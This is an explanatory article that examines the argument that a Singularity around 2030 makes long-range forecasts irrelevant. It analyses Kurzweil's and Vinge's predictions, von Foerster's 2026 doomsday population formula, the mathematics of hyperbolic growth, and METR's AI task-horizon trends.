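# The Singularity around 2030 and the argument that it makes other long-range forecasts irrelevant

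## The claim, its premises and who has made it

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and technological change becomes radically faster. Some people who expect it, a number of them as early as 2030, argue that forecasts running to 2100 are not worth making or acting on. Trends such as sea-level rise, population ageing and public debt unfold over decades, and these people argue that the Singularity will have transformed the world long before such trends run their course and do the expected damage.

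In March 2007, a blogger made the whole argument in a few lines in a post called *Global Warming vs. The Singularity*. The post responded to a draft report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which the Associated Press had obtained. According to the draft, hundreds of millions of people would be short of water within a couple of decades, floods would drive tens of millions from their homes each year, and by 2080 hundreds of millions could face starvation. The blogger argued that even if the panel was completely right about warming, its analysis was "bogus" because its scientists had failed to grasp the "Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for the idea that technology improves exponentially. The blogger thought humanity was unlikely to survive until 2050, but that if it did, the world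 would contain superhuman machines and would therefore be unpredictable. The post ends by arguing that climate change won't matter if people fail to deal with the dangers that could wipe them out, and will be trivial to solve if they succeed, which would make a forecast about 2080 useless in either case.

### Two dates under one name

Kurzweil built reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers before he became famous for forecasting. His law concerns exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In a profile by Fortune (2007), he tells a conference audience that information technologies double in power every year, which multiplies their power by about a thousand in ten years. One of his favourite examples is the Human Genome Project, which had finished 1% of its work after seven of its fifteen years. Critics called the goal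 impossible, but seven more annual doublings take 1% past 100%. He expects the same growth to spread to medicine, energy and the rest of the economy, because "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". The argument about climate depends on that extension, because a trend in the price of computing would otherwise have little bearing on how much coal people burn.

People often use three terms in this literature interchangeably. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people; some forecasters add physical tasks. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each generation faster than the last. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined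 a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He thought this first machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile.

The Singularity is the upheaval that is supposed to follow. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes it as a future period in which change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin (2026) describes the claimed change as "almost instantaneous". The difference between a period and an instant matters for the dates.

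Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *„Profetul” singularității*, notes that he kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a *Popular Mechanics* column reprinted by a Croatian newspaper in November 2026, Darren Orf (2026) still puts the Singularity within 19 years. (Fortune's profile has machines overtaking people in 2027, but gives the same date for the Singularity.) Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge gradually over the 16 years between the two events. In Mediafax's summary, brain–computer interfaces and tiny robots in the brain arrive during the 2030s, and human intelligence has grown a millionfold by 2045.

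Forecasts of "the Singularity around 2030" often combine the predicted date of AGI with the consequences of a later event, which Kurzweil puts in 2045. Someone could defend this by assuming that an intelligence explosion would take only months or a few years. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term, took roughly that view in 1993, when he wrote that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. But anyone who cites Kurzweil for a Singularity in 2030 is adding an assumption that Kurzweil does not make.

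People have recently used the word even more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman meant one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is much milder than an event beyond which people can no longer follow what is happening, and forecasters of slow trends could accept it and keep most of their forecasts.

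### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology grows exponentially or faster.
2. The growth curve reaches superhuman AI around 2030.
3. Once superhuman AI exists, the world changes radically within years.
4. The slow trend in question does its main damage later than that.
5. After such a change, either nobody can forecast what happens or the problem becomes easy to solve.

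Therefore long-range forecasts that leave the Singularity out are irrelevant.

Premise 1 includes the words "or faster" because doubling once a year is too slow to produce the growth Kurzweil predicts. In a 2006 interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, he says that information technology doubles its power every year and will be a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Twenty-five doublings multiply a quantity by about 34 million. A billionfold increase takes thirty, so the doubling time would have to average about ten months. Kurzweil is also the usual authority for premise 2. In a set of questions and answers for his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that machines will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century" and then soar past it.

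Premise 3 covers the sixteen years between Kurzweil's dates. Without it, superhuman AI could arrive in 2030 and the climate of 2060 could still look much as the IPCC expects. The premise is about the physical world as well as software. A machine could design a better machine overnight while every power station stayed the same, and the argument holds only if the power stations change too, or if something else changes the outcome just as much.

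Premise 4 is a comparison of dates that has to be made separately for each trend. The blogger of 2007 expected superhuman machines by 2050. If the Singularity comes in that year, the water shortages in the Associated Press story fall before it and the starvation of 2080 falls after it, so the argument would excuse people from worrying about the starvation but not about the shortages. If the date is 2030, nearly everything on the list falls after it. The year therefore matters a great deal to the argument, even though "some time this century" might seem precise enough.

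Premise 5 can lead to the conclusion in two ways. If the world after the Singularity is unpredictable, there is no basis for forecasting the damage, but also none for assuming it won't happen. If the problem becomes easy to solve, the forecast of damage is too high, but that claim is itself a forecast. *Global Warming vs. The Singularity* makes both claims within a few sentences, saying that the world of 2050 is not predictable and that climate change in it will be a trivial problem for any humanity that survives. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out a similar tension between Kurzweil's habit of extending his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and Vinge's thesis that nobody can predict what happens after it.

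Neither the blogger nor Kurzweil asserts all five premises with a date of 2030. The blogger argues that the future becomes unpredictable and dismisses the IPCC, but expects the machines in 2050. Kurzweil predicts machines of human intelligence in 2029 but the upheaval in 2045, and he hardly relies on the Singularity in his remarks on climate. The full claim combines their views and is more sweeping than what either of them wrote.

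None of the listed premises is specific to climate, so they would also make a pension fund's tables or a treasury's debt forecast irrelevant. Kurzweil (2006), in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, applies the same reasoning to the human lifespan. He calls large extensions of life inevitable and says that the idea is dangerous only from "current linear perspectives". A demographer who forecasts the number of retired people in 2070 from present death rates would be making the linear assumption he rejects.

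### Kurzweil on climate forecasts

Kurzweil's criticism of forecasters was at first about forecasts of technology. In a 2001 text, reproduced in a mailing-list message about his Singularity page, he writes that most long-range forecasts of technical feasibility badly underestimate what is coming because forecasters assume that progress will continue at its present pace, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. He instead expects the twenty-first century to see something like twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. Climate forecasts, by contrast, concern ice, oceans and air, and technology affects them through emissions and through whatever people do about the consequences.

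Kurzweil applied the argument to global warming in 2006, after Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had brought the subject wide news coverage that year. In an online discussion at the *Washington Post*, he remarked that nobody in the debate was mentioning nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. He said it would end the need for fossil fuels within 20 years. That July, the Forbes Nanotech Report (2006), an investment newsletter, quoted the remark at the start of an article on companies working on solar cells and batteries.

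He repeated the point at more length the next year. The website Edge had asked a group of thinkers what they were optimistic about, and Kurzweil (2007) replied with *I'm Confident About Energy, the Environment, Longevity, and Wealth*. He was only optimistic that humanity would avoid catastrophes such as an engineered virus, but he was confident about energy. He wrote that almost all the discussions of global warming he had seen "fail to consider" what future nanotechnology could do, and that within twenty years cheap nano-engineered solar panels would meet all energy needs without fossil fuels. A few months later he told Fortune that Gore's slides were "ludicrous" because they did not account for anything like the technological progress to come.

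The remark people quote most often against long-range climate forecasts comes from *Ray Kurzweil: The h+ interview* (Sirius and Orca, 2009), published in the magazine *h+*. The interviewers had asked whether new technologies could prevent a catastrophe like the one predicted by James Lovelock, the ecologist behind the Gaia hypothesis, who expected more than six billion people to die by the end of the century, mostly because of climate change. Kurzweil answered that they absolutely could. He said such projections rested on "linear thinking", "as if nothing's going to happen over the next 50 or 100 ...", and called this ridiculous. He was responding to Lovelock's forecast, which was far more extreme than the IPCC draft of 2007, but his reason would apply to any century-long projection that holds technology fixed, so it is fair to read him as objecting to the method in general.

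In the same answer, Kurzweil said that the world had warmed by only one degree Fahrenheit in a hundred years, so there had been no dramatic warming so far. This makes his answer a weaker example of the argument, because he was partly doubting the size of the problem, which is a reason for not worrying about it that has nothing to do with machines. The argument does not need that doubt, and the blogger of 2007 had accepted the IPCC's science.

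These statements rely very little on the Singularity. Kurzweil's evidence was the growth of solar power, which he said was doubling every two years. He expected those doublings to solve the problem before 2030, well ahead of his Singularity in 2045 and without any machine having to exceed human intelligence. He was still saying much the same to Lauren Feeney (2011) in *Futurist Ray Kurzweil isn't worried about climate change*, and again in 2013 in *Artificial Intelligence Will Save Humans From Ourselves*, where the answer on energy is solar panels despite the title. His case on climate therefore uses premise 1 and the "easy to solve" half of premise 5, and could succeed or fail whatever happens to AI.

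### A strong claim and a weak claim

People who cite Kurzweil draw two conclusions. The strong claim is that one should ignore long-range forecasts that leave out the Singularity. The weak claim is that forecasters should make long-range forecasts conditional on AI progress. A forecast for 2100 would then give one figure for a world where AI advances slowly and another for a world where it transforms the economy in the 2030s.

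The 2007 post makes the strong claim. Asked whether warming will have the predicted effects, its writer replies "Who cares?" Kurzweil's remarks of 2006 and early 2007 are closer to the weak claim. He complains about an omission, which a climate economist could fix by adding a scenario with very cheap solar power. When he calls projections ridiculous, he leans towards the strong claim, but even then he wants people to develop and build the new energy technologies, so he does not seem to think the subject is closed.

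*Kurz-borg*, a blog post of August 2006, combines Kurzweil's ideas with those of Bjørn Lomborg, the Danish author of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, who held that money spent on cutting emissions would do more good elsewhere. The blogger takes from Lomborg the UN panel's expectation that sea level will rise one to two feet over the next hundred years. The blogger accepts that temperatures will rise and cause trouble if people go on burning petrol as they do now, but calls that condition "patently false" because at least one technological transformation is likely within the century. The blogger therefore finds it hard to know how seriously to take the theory of global warming as a guide to action, and recommends clean water and literacy for the poor first, then research into carbon capture and replacements for oil.

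Up to a point this is the weak claim, and climate scientists would recognise it. Much of what they publish about 2100 describes what would happen under stated assumptions (projections), rather than what will happen (forecasts). If an assumption may fail, that is a reason to run the projection again with a different one. The blogger instead goes from "the condition won't hold" to "the result is a poor guide", which is the strong claim or close to it. A reader who agreed with the post cautioned in the comments that decline can be exponential too, and that one nuclear war could send a society back to where it started. If departures from the smooth path can go in either direction, the failure of the assumption does not by itself show that the projected harm is too high.

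The two claims also require very different degrees of belief. A person can safely ignore a forecast only if they are nearly certain that all five premises are true. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). That is more than enough for the weak claim, because a forecast should clearly account for a possibility that likely.

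If the strong claim is right, an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall meant to last until 2100 can ignore the sea-level projections. If only the weak claim is right, the engineer needs those projections and a second set that assumes energy and construction become very cheap at some date after 2030, and still has to decide how much wall to build now.

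## Long-run growth curves that end at a date

The argument depends on a date for superhuman AI, and some growth formulas produce a specific date. In these formulas, growth speeds up so sharply that the quantity becomes infinite at a definite moment, after which the formula gives no sensible answer. Fitting such a formula to the history of population or technology gives a date for that moment, and several published fits put it between 2026 and 2029.

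### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = k·x

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows and k is its constant percentage growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/k. x is finite at every date, however large k is. Something that grows at 4% a year is about 2.7 times as large after 25 years and about 22,000 times as large after 250.

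Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a), with a above 0

Dividing both sides of dx/dt = k·x^(1+a) by x gives a percentage growth rate of k·x^a. If a = 1, doubling x also doubles its growth rate. The solution, starting from a size x0, is x = x0·(1 − a·k·x0^a·t)^(−1/a). The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(a·k·x0^a) years, when x becomes infinite.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

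dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Growth is fastest when x is half of K and then slows.

Suppose x is growing at 4% a year at the start of 2005, and a = 1. It doubles in 12.5 years. By then it is growing at 8% a year, so the next doubling takes 6.25 years and the one after that takes 3.125. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so even infinitely many of them add up to only 25 years, and the formula breaks down at the start of 2030. A year before that, x is still only 25 times its 2005 size.

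The date depends heavily on a, and early data say little about a:

| a | Size at the start of 2010 (2005 = 100) | When the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 122 | Never |
| 0.5 | 123 | 2055 |
| 1 | 125 | 2030 |
| 1.5 | 127 | About 2022 |

After five years the four curves differ by at most about 4%, and errors of that size are common in historical statistics. A longer record narrows the range only if the same law held throughout the period it covers.

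### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known formula of this kind appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gathered 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They argued that in most species a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows along a logistic curve. But because people communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate would rise with its size.

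The formula that fitted their data best was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with a at about 1.01, almost the same as in the 2030 example. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when about 3 billion were alive. It reaches infinity 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) quotes a simpler version with an exponent of 1 and a constant of 215,000, which makes sense only if the population is in millions.

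The three researchers named an exact day, although their margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears about overpopulation. The claim in its subtitle was also conditional, since the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. That makes the claim a projection in the sense that climate scientists use. The researchers' 1962 follow-up, listed in a bibliography by Stuart Umpleby, an academic who followed the debate for decades, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

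"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" supported its date by calculating that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the curve had to be extended by only 4% of the length of the record to reach the date.

The length of this extrapolation, about four percent of the period from the year 1 to 1958, is a misleading measure of how far it went. According to the formula, the population had doubled about five times in that period and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. The margin of error of five and a half years covered only the scatter of past estimates around the curve and assumed that the same law would continue to hold. It therefore left out the most important possibility, that the law would stop holding.

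The forecast did well for a while. World population grew so fast after 1960 that it exceeded the formula's prediction, and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. But the growth rate had already begun to fall. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking site, dates the slowdown to the 1960s and attributes it mainly to lower birth rates. IBTimes UK reports that population dropped below the curve around 1993, while Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, puts it still slightly above the curve in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, very close to the actual figure.

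After that, the formula and the actual population diverged quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025 it gives 96 billion, almost twelve times the United Nations figure of 8.23 billion for that year, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces. The formula also has the population growing at about 53% a year by then, whereas DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives 0.8%. On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive.

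The growth rate turned down in the 1960s, but the total still seemed to fit the hyperbola about thirty years later. A close fit to the latest totals is therefore weak evidence that growth is still following a similar curve today, and the growth rate gives an earlier warning of a slowdown.

Von Foerster and his colleagues said that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global rate is now slightly below half that level, according to IBTimes UK, and it fell without the worldwide control mechanism they had imagined. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

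The date was sensitive to the exponent, even with two thousand years of data. A physics blog post called *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve themselves. Moving doomsday to around 2100 and raising the power in the formula from 0.99 to 1.17 still gives a reasonable fit by eye. In the notation used above, that lowers a from about 1.01 to 0.85. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a logistic-type ceiling. The resulting curve also follows the later population figures and has no doomsday.

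### Could AI restart the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, attributes von Foerster's curve to a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology supports more people. If each link works, growth speeds up as the population gets larger, and the population follows a hyperbola.

On this account, the loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth stopped speeding up as technology improved. Technology continued to advance, but the number of people who could advance it no longer kept up, and machinery did not make up for the shortfall. Alexander thinks AI might restore the loop because it could turn money into researchers without anyone having to raise and educate children first. A company could spend its profits on computers that do research, sell the results and buy more computers.

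Whether the repaired loop would be hyperbolic depends on how productive the extra researchers are. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. A has an exponent below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially if L is constant.

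If AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it runs on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, so a = λ − β in the notation of the hyperbola. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if λ is larger than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth is slower than exponential.

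Alexander's explanation of the past has some independent support. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. But the explanation doesn't give a date for the future. A feedback loop made of computers would have its own growth rate and exponent, and neither can be estimated from data about human families. Nothing in the mechanism links von Foerster's 2026 to forecasts of AGI around 2030.

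### Curves drawn through the milestones of history

Other researchers have looked for an end date in lists of turning points, from the Big Bang to the Internet, although turning points are harder to count than people.

In 2002, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis combined thirteen such lists into 28 "canonical" milestones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints them with their dates. Early ones include the first stars, the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion of animal forms. Agriculture is number 19, the industrial revolution is number 25, and the last combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. He assumed that all 28 were equally important and measured the pace of change as one divided by the gap until the next milestone. By this measure, change is ten times as fast when milestones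 come 50 years apart as when they come 500 years apart.

Kurzweil used these milestones in several charts near the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near* as part of his evidence that change was accelerating towards a technological Singularity.

Modis fitted two curves to the data, an exponential and a logistic. The exponential predicts further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic predicts them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515, with the pace of change peaking around now and then declining. Modis sees no event since 1995 that ranks with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the logistic is proving the better fit.

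His exponential curve also has an end date, which ordinary exponential growth does not, because he plots the pace of change against the number of the milestone instead of the calendar year. On his figures, each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of future milestones would all occur by about 2022.

Other researchers fitted a hyperbola to the calendar dates directly. Bellina and colleagues give the results for Modis's milestones and for a similar list of "biological phase transitions":

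- Modis's milestones: milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)
- Biological phase transitions: milestones per year = 1.886 ÷ (2027 − year)

Under the first formula, each milestone is about 61% as far from 2029 as the one before it. This implies a rate of one milestone every 14 years in 2000 and one every two years in 2025, with between five and six milestones from 1995 to November 2026. It also implies about twelve more in the last year before the 2029 date, even excluding the final day, each as significant as the Internet.

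The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change and published these two fits, was struck by how close their dates are to von Foerster's. But the two lists of milestones hardly count as separate evidence, because according to Bellina and colleagues they describe the same phenomena with slight variations. Bellina and colleagues also object to treating population and milestones as one process. The number of people rises hyperbolically to infinity in von Foerster's formula, whereas in the milestone formulas the number of milestones per year does so and the running total rises much more slowly.

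A more basic problem is that people choose milestones in hindsight and remember recent history in finer detail. If a historian picks events 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before the time of writing, the gaps halve each time, and a curve drawn through them ends in the historian's own day. A historian who did the same in 1500 would find a singularity around 1500. The lists behind the dates of 2027 and 2029 were compiled around the turn of the century, so this habit would produce a date within a few decades of then whether or not a Singularity was coming.

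Modis's table has clear signs of a bias toward recent events. One entry combines the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs, which appeared tens of millions of years apart, with the first use of tools. Yet the modern physics and inventions of around 1900, the developments around the Second World War, and the Internet and human genome are three separate milestones within a century. Every milestone counts equally, so the Internet and the human genome together have the same weight as the origin of life.

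The hindsight problem also weakens Modis's case for a slowdown. He finds that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the latest point, the 45-year gap between the milestones he dates to 1950 and 1995. On his exponential, that gap would be about 29 years. Moving the last milestone back to the personal computers of the late 1970s would remove most of the evidence that change has slowed. His claim that nothing of the first rank has happened since 1995 is just as hard to check. Someone could count smartphones, gene editing and large language models as three milestones now, or group them into a single cluster in 2050. Modis himself proposes a similar cluster for 2033, made up of achievements in AI, robotics and bioengineering.

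Korotayev accepts the hyperbola as a description of the past, but he reads its end date as a turning point after which the pace of change begins to decline, not as the start of a technological takeoff. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette made a similar point in 2001. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes a passage in which they regarded such singularities as mathematical idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

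Population growth supports this reading, though the change of regime came decades before 2026, because no real population could have followed the curve to the end. The calculated date is therefore better understood as the latest time by which the pattern must break. If a slowdown follows, then, contrary to the argument, forecasts of ageing or sea level would become easier to rely on, because technology would change less each decade.

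### Which equations reach infinity

Economists who model an intelligence explosion often use the hyperbolic formula, in which any growth faster than exponential ends at a date. Ord shows that this is a feature of that particular formula. Suppose x grows at speed f(x), where f is any positive function. The time x takes to grow by a small amount is that amount divided by f(x), so the time it takes to grow from x0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) over that range. x reaches infinity at a date if and only if this integral is finite.

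| Speed of growth f(x) | Type of growth | Does it reach infinity at a date? |
|---|---|---|
| x | Exponential | No |
| x·log(x) | Doubly exponential | No |
| x·(log(x))² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| x^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| x² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

In doubly exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

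Kurzweil thought this kind of growth most likely. In a 2003 exchange with Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord describes, he preferred the x·log(x) equation because it avoids infinity. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out that he derives formulas for hyperbolic growth in an appendix to his 2005 book and then dismisses them for much the same reason. In the main text, reproduced by The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, he writes that growth rates will look "essentially vertical" before mid-century but still be finite.

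Some of Kurzweil's other remarks could give the impression of an end date. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess criticises his claim that progress will double in fourteen years after 2000, then double again in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and the series would end in 2028, but two steps are too few to establish that pattern. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth, successive batches of progress, each worth twenty years at the pace of 2000, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. This series begins much like Kurzweil's, but its later steps shrink too slowly for it ever to end. Over the century it comes to about 15,000 years of progress, not far from the 20,000 he predicted in 2001.

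*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, goes further than Kurzweil. It finds no theoretical basis for expecting infinite growth and adds that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Population growth before the 1960s is a large exception to the second claim. The first claim is stronger, and Ord's treatment of time gives a reason for it.

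The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to design a chip and build it, or train a model and test it, before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth at a speed of x², which is hyperbolic in the continuous formula, is only doubly exponential when each round takes a fixed time. Bellina and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own models, which become infinite only when they replace separate steps with a smooth curve.

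Growth reaches infinity by a fixed date only if generations shorten quickly enough for all of them together to take a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. If the generations shorten more slowly, so that the tenth takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as long, the total time is infinite and there is no end date, however much each generation achieves.

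Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Some improvements to the software around a model take seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would begin with the exponential progress of human researchers, speed up as AI took over their work, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off. A hyperbola fitted to the middle of that sequence would reach infinity at a definite date, even though actual progress would stay finite.

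Measurements taken during the explosion would not show whether a curve will reach infinity either, because that depends on its whole future course. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would always be finite, though many people would take those first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

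The upheaval is still possible. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. That would be enough to disrupt many long-range forecasts, so the argument doesn't depend on a mathematical singularity. Without one, though, the date can't be read directly from a formula.

The date then has to come from comparing machines with people. Kendiukhov distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity. In his example, machines start at a hundredth of human ability and double every 18 months, so they overtake people after about ten years. They then take over their own improvement, and the formula reaches infinity about two years later. Only those last two years depend on hyperbolic growth.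 Kendiukhov admits that the starting gap is extremely hard to measure. However, a tenfold error would move the date by only about five years, provided the doublings continue at the same pace.

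## The case for around 2030 from computing and AI

One way to predict when superhuman AI will arrive is to estimate how far machines are behind people and how fast they are catching up. Early forecasters measured both in computing power. Since 2025, most of the argument has been about the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish without help.

### Computing power and the human brain

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely for this reason, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for the previous thirty years, so he also gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The midpoint of that range is late 2017, so citing Vinge for a Singularity around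 2030 treats the end of his range as his best guess.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His forecast was therefore broader than today's case for 2030, which relies almost entirely on the first route.

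Nobody knew how much hardware was needed to match the human brain. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in about 2007 and the second in about 2042. Most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years, which is fairly close to Vinge's own range. He added that intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would be tricky.

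Kurzweil's date of 2029 comes from a more detailed version of the same comparison. According to his Law of Accelerating Returns, engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, so each improvement speeds up the next. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he tracks this by how many calculations per second $1,000 can buy. He estimates the brain's capacity by starting with regions whose functions researchers had managed to imitate, such as parts of the visual and auditory systems, and scaling up to the whole brain. This gives between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he uses the higher figure to be cautious.

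He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 by about 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2020. Brain scanning would let researchers copy the brain's methods and build good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years for a machine to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. The 2045 date depends on a different threshold. He calculated that by then the machine intelligence produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

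As in Kendiukhov's example, steady doublings of computing power would soon make up for a large error in estimating how much is needed to match the brain. Kurzweil thought that simulating every connection in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, a hundred thousand times his lowest estimate, but if computing power doubles every year, it will grow that much in about 17 years. Software is a bigger problem, because a trend in hardware prices can't show what anyone will manage to do with the hardware. Today's leading AI systems learned mostly from huge collections of text and from practice on tasks, and their designers did not build them by copying the brain. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, part of his reasoning will still have been wrong.

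### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, uses a measure closer to what people want to know. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new shorter ones, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models do well on tasks that take a person seconds and badly on tasks that take days, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

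probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day, because the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model runs.

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. The formula gives a ratio of four between the 50% and 80% horizons when b is 1.

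A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the time horizon has to double about seven times from 16 hours to reach it, or about nine times from the four-hour horizon at 80% success. The date depends on how long each doubling takes. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Several later estimates were about four months, and the longer trend since 2019 is about seven months (207 days).

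| Doubling time | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 207 days | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

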